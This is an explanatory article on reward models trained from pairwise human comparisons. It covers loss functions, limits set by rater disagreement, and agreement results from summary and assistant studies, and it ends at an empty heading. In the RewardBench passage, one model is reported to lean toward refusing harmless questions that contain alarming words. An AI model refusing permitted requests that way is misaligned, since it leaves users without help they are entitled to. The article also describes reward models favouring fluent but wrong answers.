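# Reward models trained on pairwise comparisons: how well they match human raters, and what that shows about machines evaluating outcomes

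## Payoff judgment and how a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a single score to an output, such as an answer to a question, a summary, a picture or a piece of code. Developers train the model on pairwise comparisons, in which a person (the rater) looks at two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. The trained model can then score outputs that no rater has seen, and the scores should predict which of them people would prefer. Developers of language models use these scores in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

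Economists distinguish judgment, which is finding out how good an outcome is, from prediction, which is finding out what state the world is in or will be in. In 2018 the University of Toronto economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argued that machines were becoming good at prediction but that judgment remained a human task. Reward models make that division harder to maintain because they predict evaluations.

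### The decision problem

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, start from a standard problem of choice under uncertainty. A decision-maker picks an action x. The world is in some state θ, which the decision-maker does not know for certain. Each pairing of an action with a state has a payoff u(x, θ), a number for how good or bad the result is for the person deciding. A prediction is a signal s about the state. It turns the decision-maker's prior beliefs F(θ) into sharper ones, F(θ | s), and the best action is the one with the highest expected payoff:

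choose x to maximize ∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s)

*Human Judgment and AI Pricing* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) points out that if the prediction is perfect, the integral drops out and the problem becomes choosing the best x for a known θ. Someone still has to know u. Textbooks take u as given, but Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb ask how a decision-maker comes to know it, and they call that process judgment. *Prediction and Judgment*, a set of lecture slides by Gans (2018), defines judgment as working out the value of actions in a given state.

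Their everyday example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. The numbers here are invented. A fraud detector gives a 5% chance that the payment is fraudulent. The bank gains 2 from approving a legitimate payment and loses 100 from approving a fraudulent one. Refusing a fraudulent payment costs nothing, while refusing a legitimate one annoys a customer, which costs the bank 10. Approving then has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 100 = −3.1, and refusing has an expected payoff of 0.95 × (−10) = −9.5, so the bank should approve. If an annoyed customer cost the bank only 1, refusing would have an expected payoff of −0.95, and the bank should refuse, even though the predicted chance of fraud is still 5%.

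In medicine, likewise, a machine reading a scan might report that a liver mass has a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of being an artefact. Before anyone can decide on a biopsy, someone has to judge how good or bad it would be to do one, or to do nothing, in each of those cases.

In the simplest version of the economists' formal model, there are two equally likely states and two actions. The safe action always pays S. The risky action pays either a high amount R or a low amount r in each state, and the decision-maker has to exercise judgment to learn which. Let R = 10, S = 4 and r = −4, with even odds of R or r in each state. Without prediction or judgment, the risky action has an expected payoff of 3, so the decision-maker takes the safe 4. A perfect prediction of the state changes nothing, because the risky action still has an expected payoff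 of 3 in either state. Judgment alone, if it were free, would raise the expected payoff to 5.5, because a quarter of the time the risky action turns out to pay 10 in both states, and otherwise the safe action is best. Judgment and prediction together give 7. The prediction is therefore worth 1.5 to someone who knows the payoffs and nothing to someone who doesn't, which is why the economists expected cheap prediction to make judgment more valuable in many settings.

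Agrawal and colleagues gave more than one account of where the knowledge of payoffs comes from. In the first paper it comes from thought, which takes time, and in the pricing paper it comes from experience. The pricing paper assumes that a person has to experience a state to learn the risky action's payoff there, and that someone who takes the safe action learns nothing. A later paper, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), divides judgment into two kinds. Payoff judgment is the ability to know which action to take in a given state, as when a physician matches a treatment to a diagnosis. Opportunity judgment is the ability to notice something worth starting or improving. Reward models bear on payoff judgment, since the request and the outputs already exist by the time a score is needed.

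### What the economists claimed in 2018

The strongest wording is in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), which says that, "at the moment", judgment is "uniquely human" because no machine can form the payoffs. Agrawal and colleagues had explained in their January paper that, apart from some rudimentary experimentation in closed environments, an AI then had no way to impute a utility function that resides with humans. They concluded that finding payoffs was "not a prediction problem", and in a footnote they treat the claim that only humans can exercise judgment as an assumption of their model. The book chapter version, *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019), keeps both the reason and the assumption.

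The clearest hedge is in the pricing paper, where Agrawal and colleagues write that only a human can develop knowledge of the utility function "at present". In a footnote, they add that machines may over time learn to predict it by observing human decisions, a possibility they left for future work. Years later, in the Justified Posteriors podcast episode *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks*, Goldfarb agreed with less hesitation that a machine with enough data can in principle learn to predict judgment, though he named limits to this. The 2018 claim described the technology of the day, so it would be unfair to treat it as a forecast that machines would never do this work.

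The bank example shows how the guess could work. With the first set of numbers, approving a payment beats refusing it as long as the chance of fraud is below 12/112, or about 10.7%. (The 12 is the difference between gaining 2 and losing 10 on a legitimate payment.) With the second set, the threshold falls to 3/103, or about 2.9%. If an observer doesn't know the payoffs but sees the bank's staff approve payments with an 8% chance of fraud and refuse those with a 13% chance, the observer can infer that the staff treat a mistaken approval as between about 7 and 12 times as bad as a mistaken refusal. This is the ratio the staff act on, but they could be wrong about what an annoyed customer costs the bank, and the observer would then copy the error.

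### From a rater's choice to a score

A reward model makes a similar inference from choices between outputs. Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 2* of a course that accompanies his book. A rater compares two responses to a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One says that molecules in the atmosphere scatter short blue wavelengths of sunlight more than long ones. The other says that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff" and that it is basically just physics. The rater picks the first. That choice, stored with the request and both responses, is one training example.

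Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of this kind for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early and much-copied project at OpenAI. The outputs were short summaries of Reddit posts, some written by language models and some by the people who wrote the posts. To build the reward model, the researchers took a language model they had already trained to write summaries and attached a new final layer that outputs one number, the score r. The model's input is a post together with a summary. The new layer starts with random values, so the scores are meaningless before training.

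Training needs a rule that connects two scores to a rater's choice. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). Neural networks naturally produce numbers that can also be negative, so developers write each strength as e raised to the power of a score. A line of algebra then gives

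P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability that the rater picks A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher and 88% if A scores 2 points higher. Each additional point multiplies the odds of picking A by about 2.7.

The training loss is the penalty that the training procedure tries to make small. For one comparison it is

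loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

that is, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater actually made. This is the ordinary loss for a two-way classification task. The table gives its value when the rater picked A.

| Score gap, r_A − r_B | Predicted chance that the rater picks A | Loss if the rater picked A |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
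| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |

After each batch of comparisons, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss, which raises the scores of chosen outputs relative to rejected ones. Each pair's contribution to the adjustment is proportional to the probability the model gave to the wrong answer. That probability is 0.88 when the model scores the rejected output 2 points higher and 0.12 when it scores the chosen output 2 points higher, so the mistake counts about seven times as much as the equally confident correct answer. Developers typically train on the data only once, according to Lambert, because further passes tend to make the model fit quirks of the particular comparisons.

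Suppose that 100 raters look at the same pair of outputs and 73 of them pick A. The average loss is lowest when the model predicts a 73% chance that a rater picks A, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1. If 99 of them pick A, the best gap is about 4.6. The gap therefore reflects how reliably people choose one output over the other, not how much better they think it is. If everyone preferred A only slightly, the gap would still be large. To account for strength of preference, Meta's Llama 2 project asked raters how much better the chosen output was and subtracted a margin from the score gap inside the loss, so that the model had to learn larger gaps for stronger preferences. According to Lambert, the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing improvements from it at scale.

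Only differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 5 to every score leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so a score of 3.2 doesn't by itself show whether an output is good. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Because every comparison involves two outputs for the same request, a developer could even add a different constant for each request without changing the loss. The comparisons therefore can't establish whether a score of 2 on a poem and a score of 2 on a tax question represent equally good work. The economists' payoffs are also partly arbitrary, since only the relative payoffs of the available actions affect a choice. But the bank needs the sizes of those differences, because it has to weigh a likely small loss against an unlikely large one.

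The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that a single score per output can capture people's preferences. If A scores one point above B and B scores one point above C, A must score two points above C, and the model predicts that raters will pick A over C 88% of the time. It cannot represent circular preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert argues that real preferences violate this assumption and related ones: they drift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular when the outputs are complex. He calls the Bradley-Terry model a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and remained in use.

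### Putting the score to use

Developers can optimize against a trained reward model. The simplest method is best-of-n, in which a language model generates n outputs for a request, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. This leaves the language model unchanged. A variant called rejection sampling also trains the language model on the high-scoring outputs, so that it starts to produce similar outputs on its own.

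Reinforcement learning changes the language model directly. In the setup of Stiennon and colleagues, the language model writes a summary, the reward model scores the finished text, and a training algorithm called PPO makes high-scoring summaries more probable in future. The quantity that the algorithm maximizes has a second term:

reward = r − β · log(probability under the new model / probability under the original model)

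The constant β controls the size of the penalty for drifting away from the original model. A summary that has become ten times as probable as it was under the original model loses 2.3β points. The researchers say the penalty keeps the language model from collapsing onto a single way of writing, and keeps its outputs close to the kind the reward model was trained on, where the scores have some basis. The method worked well enough to become popular. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained only on human-written examples. The researchers could then collect comparisons of the new outputs, retrain the reward model and repeat the process.

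### Scoring an output and valuing an outcome

If we treat the output as the action x and the request as evidence about the state θ, the score r resembles an estimate of the payoff u(x, θ), more closely in some cases than in others. Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two different language models, and asks which is better. If the point of the poem is to please a reader, then a reader's choice is about as good a measure of the payoff as anyone could get. The match is a little weaker for the summaries. The researchers defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to a person who can read nothing else, but the raters had the post in front of them, so they had to imagine that person.

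For most requests that lead to action, the rater's judgment is further removed from the actual payoff. For example, the bank's fraud team might ask a language model what to do about a suspicious payment, and a rater might compare two written recommendations. The rater can check whether the reasoning is coherent. But the bank won't learn whether the payment was fraudulent, or whether the customer closed the account after a refusal, until weeks later, long after the comparison has entered the training data. The reward model's input is even more limited. It contains only the request and the output, so any fact about the state that is missing from both can affect the score only through patterns in past choices. In the economists' pricing model, people learn payoffs by experiencing the consequences of an action, whereas a rater in a typical comparison has only read two texts.

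Another problem is that a score gap reflects how consistently raters prefer one answer to another, which may not match how much the difference matters. Suppose raters compare two pairs of answers to a question about a medicine. In the first pair, the answers differ only in that one has a clumsy opening sentence. In the second, one answer has a misplaced decimal point in the dose, and most raters miss it. Training on these choices produces a wide gap for the first pair and a narrow one for the second, even though the dosing error matters more to the person who takes the medicine.

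Raters' choices may still reflect real knowledge of consequences. A pharmacist would catch the decimal point, and a reward model trained on pharmacists' choices could learn some of what they know. How much it learns is an empirical question with two parts that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the score predicts the choices of people whose choices weren't used in training, and the second is whether those people's choices track what happens when somebody acts on the output. Lambert describes the accuracy of a reward model as "a proxy for a proxy", and a high score on the first part is little evidence about the second.

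## Statistical theory: what agreement between raters does and does not limit

Researchers test how well a reward model predicts new raters' choices by having the model and a rater judge the same pairs of outputs and counting how often they pick the same one. Whether an agreement rate of, say, 70% is good depends on how predictable the raters are. Disagreement between raters limits how high the model's rate can go. This limit is usually higher than the rate at which two raters agree with each other, although that rate is commonly treated as the ceiling.

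### Why a model can agree with raters more than they agree with each other

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) shows two pairs of summaries from the dataset of Stiennon and colleagues, each judged by 22 raters. On one pair the raters split 11 to 11, so no one could predict a rater's choice more accurately than a coin toss would. On the other, all 22 chose the same summary. Most pairs fall between these extremes.

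Let p be the share of raters who prefer output A. Two raters picked at random both choose A with probability p² and both choose B with probability (1 − p)², so they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

A predictor that knows p, but not which rater it will face, does best by always naming the more popular output. It is right with probability m = max(p, 1 − p). Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, uses the same limit for emotion labels, where the unavoidable error is 1 minus the largest share. The proof that m is never below the raters' agreement rate takes one line:

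p·p + (1 − p)·(1 − p) ≤ m·p + m·(1 − p) = m

A predictor that always sides with the majority matches a randomly chosen rater more often than a second random rater does, because the second rater sometimes sides with the minority. The two rates are equal only when the raters split evenly or all agree.

Suppose each rater has a 90% chance of choosing the more popular response on half of the pairs in a test (the clear pairs) and a 60% chance on the other half (the close pairs). Two raters agree on 82% of the clear pairs and 52% of the close ones, or 67% overall. The best predictor is right on 90% and 60%, or 75% overall. A model at 70% therefore predicts a rater's choices better than a random rater does, but it misses 5 of the 25 points by which the best predictor improves on guessing.

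The missing 5 points could come from harmless errors or serious ones. A model scores exactly 70% if it always picks the more popular output on clear pairs and guesses on close ones. It also scores 70% if it picks the more popular output on every close pair but, on one clear pair in eight, picks the output that 90% of raters reject.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to test whether a model can agree with raters more than they agree with each other. Two artificial raters sorted items into two classes, with some randomness in every answer. The researchers trained a simple model on 1,000 of these answers, tested it on 100 new items, and repeated the exercise 100 times. The model's agreement with the raters averaged about 0.35 on kappa, a measure that allows for chance, compared with 0.16 between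 the raters. When the researchers gave the two raters different thresholds, the model learned a compromise between them and the difference grew. The model could agree with the raters less than they agreed with each other when they relied on information it lacked. Richie and colleagues also cite a 2017 review by Boguslav and Cohen that found 20 real systems with better scores than the agreement between their annotators.

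### Does disagreement cap reward models at 60 to 70%?

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) make a well-known version of the ceiling claim in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, which introduced RewardBench, a collection of test pairs for reward models. They write that older test sets, such as Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and OpenAI's summary comparisons, have "ceilings on accuracy between 60 and 70%" because annotators disagree.

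If raters agree at a rate a on a single pair, the formulas above give a limit of (1 + √(2a − 1))/2 for that pair. Across many pairs with an average agreement rate of a, the limit can be anywhere from a up to this value, depending on how the disagreement is spread among the pairs. For example, the limit is between 60% and 72% when average agreement is 60%, and between 70% and 82% when it is 70%.

The paper's results also exceed the stated range. One model matched the recorded choice on 75.7% of the 6,192 helpfulness pairs, and another on 76.7% of the 9,000 summary pairs. With samples that large, the standard error is about half a point, so chance can't explain scores this far above 70%. Developers had trained some of the high-scoring models on other comparisons from the same collections. That helps a model learn those raters' habits, but it couldn't raise a limit set by the raters' disagreement.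 The 60 to 70% range is better read as a rough description of what models usually scored on these sets.

Estimating the limit accurately takes many raters per pair. If three raters judge a pair on which people split evenly, they are unanimous a quarter of the time and otherwise divide two to one. The majority's share then averages 75%, even though nobody can predict these choices with better than 50% accuracy. Inoshita's main dataset had only 3.41 labels per text. For a task with seven emotion classes, the estimated minimum error ranged from 26% to 39% depending on the statistical method, so the same classifier could look close to its limit or far from it. Inoshita also used separate groups of annotators to estimate the limit and to score the classifier, so that chance variation in one set of labels couldn't affect both.

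### How the test changes the score

The agreement rate depends on the pairs and the standard of comparison as well as the judge. The table shows this for the example with clear and close pairs.

| Judge | Against one rater, all pairs | Against one rater, clear pairs only | Against the majority of three raters, all pairs | Against the majority of a very large panel, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
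| A random rater | 67% | 82% | 70% | 75% |
| The best predictor | 75% | 90% | 81% | 100% |
| A model that guesses on close pairs | 70% | 90% | 74% | 75% |
| A model that errs on one clear pair in eight | 70% | 80% | 75% | 94% |

Dropping the close pairs raises the score of the model that guesses on them from 70% to 90%. Researchers drop close pairs when they discard weak preferences, or when they build a test from outputs of very different quality. Lambert and colleagues filtered one of their older test sets to widen the margin between the two outputs' ratings, which should make the pairs easier. Gooding and Mansoor report that agreement between researchers in the summary data ranged from about 65% on the hardest kind of comparison to about 80% on the easiest. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) object to removing contested items, because a deployed system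 will still have to handle them.

Scoring against majority labels can favor the model that makes worse mistakes. Against a very large panel, that model scores 94%, while the one that guesses on close pairs scores 75%. A majority label records which response won but not by how much, so picking the loser of a 60–40 split lowers the score as much as picking the loser of a 90–10 split. Comparing a model's agreement with majority labels to the agreement between single raters is also unfair, because even a randomly chosen rater scores 3 points higher in the table against a majority of three than against a single rater.

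The agreement rate also depends on how researchers count ties. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs and may call a tie. Both name a winner on 70 pairs, and they name the same one on 56 of those. Both call a tie on 10 pairs, and only one of them does on the remaining 20. Their agreement rate is 66% if a tie counts as a third answer, 76% if a tie against a win counts as half an agreement, and 80% if researchers drop every pair that either rater called a tie.

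Measured agreement also varies by chance. An agreement rate q measured on n independent pairs has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n). At 70% agreement on 1,000 pairs, this is about 1.4 points, so the usual 95% interval runs from about 67% to 73%. On 100 pairs, the standard error is about 4.6 points, so a 3-point lead over a human rater could easily be due to chance.

### Kappa and calibration

Some agreement would happen even if the judges ignored the outputs. Kappa corrects for this:

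κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between judges, corrected for chance. It is 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. With two outputs in random order, chance agreement is 50%, so 67% agreement gives a kappa of 0.34 and 70% gives 0.40. The correction matters more when one answer is rare. For example, two moderators who each flag 5% of messages at random will agree on 90.5% of them, but their kappa will be 0.

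Kappa also helps compare tests that offer different numbers of answers. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) report 66% agreement and a kappa of 0.49 for experts who compared chatbot conversations and chose from three possible answers. With two equally common answers, 66% agreement would give a kappa of 0.32. But as the simulation by Richie and colleagues showed, measuring agreement between raters with kappa doesn't make it a ceiling.

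Accuracy and kappa don't take into account the probability that the score gap implies. Calibration measures how well that probability matches raters' choices. If a model is well calibrated and predicts 75% on a large group of pairs, raters will choose the favoured output on about 75% of them. In the example, a model that always picks the popular output and predicts 75% on every pair is perfectly calibrated overall, but it doesn't distinguish clear pairs from close ones. Its average training loss, the penalty from the previous section, would be 0.56, compared with 0.50 for a model that correctly predicted 90% and 60%.

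*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) measures both how close the predicted share of annotators who give an answer is to the actual share, and whether the model is least certain where people are most divided. A model can do better on the first measure and worse on the second. Suppose the actual shares on two items are 33% and 40%, so annotators are more divided on the second item. Predictions of 40% and 33% are closer overall than predictions of 15% and 40%, but they wrongly imply that annotators are more divided on the first item.

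### Scattered and systematic errors

Two judges with the same accuracy can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a company compares two chatbots on many requests, and raters would prefer chatbot A's answer on 60% of them. One automated judge is wrong on a random 30% of requests, regardless of which answer raters would prefer. It therefore picks A 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of the time. This understates A's lead, but over 10,000 requests the standard error is only half a percentage point, so the company still picks the right chatbot.

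Another judge is also wrong on 30% of requests, but only because it favours longer answers, and chatbot B writes the longer ones. All its mistakes are therefore on requests that A should have won, and it picks A 30% of the time. Collecting more requests makes the company more confident in the wrong choice.

In RewardBench's safety results, two language models had similar average scores but made different errors. When used to choose between answers, a version of Tülu 2 averaged 83.9% and a version of Stable LM 2 averaged 82.6%. On harmless questions that contain alarming words, where the right choice was the helpful answer, Tülu 2 scored 90.4% and Stable LM 2 only 56.8%. On dangerous requests, where the right choice was the refusal, Tülu 2 scored 82% and Stable LM 2 scored 93%. Stable LM 2 leaned towards refusals, which can't be seen from its average.

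A systematic error that the raters share is harder to find. In the earlier medicine example, most raters missed the decimal point. If the model misses it too, a test against those raters marks the model as correct.

### Two methods for a fairer comparison

The disagreement deconvolution separates lasting differences of opinion from slips. Gordon and colleagues define a rater's primary label as the answer the rater would give most often if they judged the same item afresh many times. The method starts from cases in which a rater judged an item twice. If raters depart from their primary label with probability f, their two answers differ with probability r = 2f(1 − f), which gives

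f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

With two possible answers, the estimated share of raters whose primary label is A becomes (p − f)/(1 − 2f), kept between 0 and 1. If raters in the running example contradict themselves on 18% of repeats, f is 0.1. The share on clear pairs then rises from 0.9 to 1, so slips account for all the apparent dissent. On close pairs it rises only from 0.6 to 0.625, so nearly all of that disagreement is real. A perfect predictor of primary labels would score about 81%. Finally, the researcher draws new test labels from the adjusted shares and scores the model against these individual labels instead of one majority label per item.

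Gordon and colleagues applied the method to a large set of online comments that raters had labelled toxic or not. They measured performance with ROC AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A popular type of model scored 0.973 against majority labels and 0.726 against the adjusted individual labels. An oracle that always gave the majority answer scored 0.734 against the individual labels, so on this measure most of the drop came from disagreement between people. The model fell further behind the oracle on precision, the share of flagged comments that are labelled toxic, scoring 0.514 against the oracle's 0.774.

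The correction is partial. On comments that the same people had labelled at least three times, it moved the accuracy estimate 27% of the way towards the figure based on their most frequent answers. It also gives no credit for an answer that a rater would have accepted as a second choice.

In the alternative annotator test, Calderon and colleagues compare a model directly with individual raters by leaving out one rater at a time. On each item, they check whether the model or the omitted rater agrees better with the remaining raters, and a tie counts as a success for both. The model beats that rater if its success rate is significantly higher than the rater's minus an allowance for the higher cost of human work. The allowance is 10 percentage points for crowdworkers, 15 for trained annotators and 20 for experts. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters. The test needs at least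 three raters, and 50 to 100 items are often enough.

A model that passes is therefore good enough for its price, but it may be somewhat worse than the people it replaces. Weak raters also make the test easier to pass. Calderon and colleagues tried it on six prompted judges, which are general language models given the raters' task without being trained for it. On nine of ten datasets, at least one judge passed with the right prompt. None passed on the tenth, which compares chatbot conversations and is the closest to a reward model's task, although GPT-4o matched the experts' majority on 68% of items. The best possible judge under this test always predicts the majority answer, like the best predictor in the ceiling argument.

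The original test requires the same raters to judge the whole set of items, which large collections of comparisons rarely provide. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether agreement among the three falls by more than a small margin. Across 18 language models and 20 datasets, 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed with the best prompt for each. One image dataset had independently known answers, so the test itself could be checked. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the human annotators passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

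The margin grows as human agreement falls, so a pass on very subjective comparisons is hard to interpret. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once chance-corrected agreement between people dropped below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where that agreement is at least 0.2, but it was lower in most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs.

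## Held-out tests on text: reward models against human raters

Researchers usually test a reward model on comparisons kept out of its training. In OpenAI's early tests on text, reward models matched a rater's choice about as often as a second rater did, on roughly 60 to 72% of pairs. On newer tests, the best models match raters' choices on between 67% and 80% of pairs. Those newer scores come without a figure for how often people agree with each other on the same pairs, so part of the rise could be due to easier pairs.

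### Summaries of Reddit posts and news articles

Stiennon and colleagues hired raters through a freelancing site and two labelling companies, and kept those who worked quickly enough and agreed with the researchers often enough on practice comparisons. A rater first read the two summaries without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. Then the rater read the post and compared the summaries on a nine-point scale, where each end meant being sure that one of them was better.

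Most pairs went to a single rater, but 10 to 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure how often raters agreed. The table gives agreement rates in percent, with standard errors. Both summaries in a pair came from the same language model, so a judge couldn't do well only by recognizing the better model's output. "Supervised" models were trained only on human-written summaries, and B stands for billions of parameters.

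| Who wrote the summaries | Rater and second rater | Rater and group of raters | Rater and 1.3B reward model | Rater and 6.7B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised model, Reddit posts | 68.6 ± 1.7 | 74.4 ± 2.0 | 65.8 ± 2.0 | 70.8 ± 1.8 |
| 6.7B supervised model, Reddit posts | 70.8 ± 2.6 | 73.1 ± 2.9 | 67.5 ± 1.1 | 69.7 ± 1.1 |
| 6.7B model after reinforcement learning, Reddit posts | 60.4 ± 5.9 | 66.0 ± 7.6 | 57.4 ± 2.0 | 62.3 ± 2.1 |
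| 6.7B supervised model, news articles | 66.9 ± 4.3 | 74.5 ± 6.8 | 64.8 ± 1.4 | 66.5 ± 1.3 |

On summaries from the 1.3B supervised model, the larger reward model matched a rater 2.2 points more often than a second rater did. That lead is smaller than its standard error of about 2.5 points, so the two are best treated as tied. A vote among at least three other raters did better than either, matching the rater 74.4% of the time. The best possible predictor must do at least as well as that vote and, by the formula in the previous section, could reach at most about 80% when raters agree 68.6% of the time. The reward model therefore fell between 4 and 10 points short of the best achievable score, subject to sampling error.

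The reward model still learned a good deal from the comparisons. Always picking the longer summary matched raters only 54.4% of the time on these pairs. Picking the summary with the higher ROUGE score, a standard automatic measure of shared wording with the human-written reference, matched them 57.7% of the time. Picking the one to which a 6.7B supervised language model assigned a higher probability matched them 61.9% of the time.

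The researchers also judged some of these pairs themselves. They agreed with each other 73% of the time (± 4 points) and with the hired raters 77% (± 2). The 6.7B reward model matched a researcher's choice 78% of the time, about as often as one rater did, while a group of raters matched a researcher's choice 84% of the time. The model predicted the researchers better than it predicted the raters it had learned from, probably because the researchers had selected and coached the raters to apply the researchers' own standard. Training on thousands of choices could pick up that standard while the raters' individual mistakes averaged out.

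Agreement was lowest on summaries from the language model that had gone through reinforcement learning, which are the kind a reward model has to rank in the later stages of training. The larger reward model matched the human rater on 62.3% of these pairs, and ROUGE fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The drop isn't clear evidence that the reward model failed, because people seem to have found these pairs harder too. Two raters agreed on only 60.4% of them, though that figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 49% to 72%.

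The 6.7B reward model, which had never seen news articles in training, matched a human rater on news summaries 66.5% of the time. A second rater matched the first 66.9% of the time. Part of the model's success could come from length alone, so these figures may overstate how well it transfers to a new kind of text. Always picking the longer summary matched the rater 62.4% of the time, 8 points more than on Reddit posts, and the model scored the longer summary higher 64.7% of the time.

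### Testing on raters left out of training

The people who tested the summary models came from the same team that supplied the training data, so a reward model could do well partly by learning its members' habits. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) checked for this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, while building InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

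The requests were far more varied than Reddit posts. Most came from OpenAI's customers, and nearly half asked for a new piece of text, such as a short story about a bear who befriends a seal. A team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each request. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 comparisons, but these are far from independent, so their number overstates the amount of evidence.

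The researchers divided the contractors into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four groups, and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until they had tested on every group, and used three random starting points. The models predicted the choices of the left-out raters 69.6% of the time (± 0.9 points), compared with 72.4% (± 0.4) for the raters they had trained on. The 2.8-point drop is too large to be due to chance, but it's small. Guessing would score 50%, so the models kept about seven-eighths of their advantage over guessing with new raters.

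Most of what these models learned was therefore common to the team. It is less clear how far this extends beyond the team, because all five groups had passed the same screening test, followed the same instructions and asked the researchers questions in the same chat room. The experiment is like testing the models on one more contractor added to the project, so it gives little evidence about how well they would match readers with no connection to it.

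The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which is the natural comparison for the model's 69.6%. OpenAI also hired a separate set of raters from the same suppliers, without a screening test, and used none of their choices in training. These raters agreed among themselves 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call them held-out raters too, but they aren't the left-out groups from the five-way test, so the gap of about 8 points between 69.6% and 77.3% doesn't measure how far the model trails people.

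The separately hired raters compared outputs from the finished language models, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the contractors did. This suggests that the preference for InstructGPT extends beyond the contractors, but it is weak evidence about the reward model. The contractors chose the largest InstructGPT over GPT-3 85% of the time, and when the difference is that obvious, people with quite different tastes would still prefer the same model.

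### Uncoached crowdworkers and calibration

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic gave raters much more freedom, largely letting them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Crowdworkers talked with a language model and at each turn picked the more helpful of two responses. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The researchers vetted workers by reading samples of their writing, but didn't check how often the workers' choices matched anyone else's.

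When the researchers did check, they agreed with crowdworkers on only about 63% of pairs, compared with 77% in the summary project. Coaching probably explains some of the gap, but it may not explain all of it because the tasks differ.

A reward model can still be useful with raters like these if it predicts how uncertain their choices are. The researchers trained models on 65% of about 140,000 comparisons and used the other 35% to check calibration. For each size of score gap, they compared the share of correct predictions with the share that the Bradley-Terry formula implies. A model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons matched the formula very closely. A model trained on both tasks was slightly under-confident, so its predictions were correct a little more often than the score gaps implied.

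This may be the most encouraging of the early results in practice. A developer who knows only that a model is 70% accurate can't tell which 30% of its predictions are wrong. With a calibrated score gap, the developer can at least find the predictions that are close to coin tosses and send those pairs to a person.

When Bai and colleagues looked only at pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They suggest this is because good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contain few of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores.

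The researchers also compared their own choices with those of the crowdworkers and a reward model on about 320 test pairs. The model agreed most often with the crowdworkers, whose choices it was trained to predict. The largest model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. With so few pairs, each rate has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so this slight lead could easily be chance. Bai and colleagues suspect the sample was poor, because the model's accuracy on it was several points lower than on the full test set.

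To get a standard that didn't depend on the crowdworkers, the researchers tested the reward model on comparisons that Anthropic had written earlier to evaluate helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The model picked the intended response 86% of the time, compared with the average of 75% they cite for people. It was confidently wrong on three pairs, and in each of these the better response admitted ignorance while the worse one was fluent but misleading.

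In the worst case, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One response apologizes for not knowing and suggests a web search. The other gives a long explanation but wrongly puts the total number of electors at 270, which is the number a candidate needs to win out of 538. The model strongly favoured the second response. This may be an unusually hard case, because Anthropic's staff wrote both responses, while the model had trained only on text from language models. A user would also be unlikely to notice an error like the wrong number of electors.

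### Strong and weak preferences

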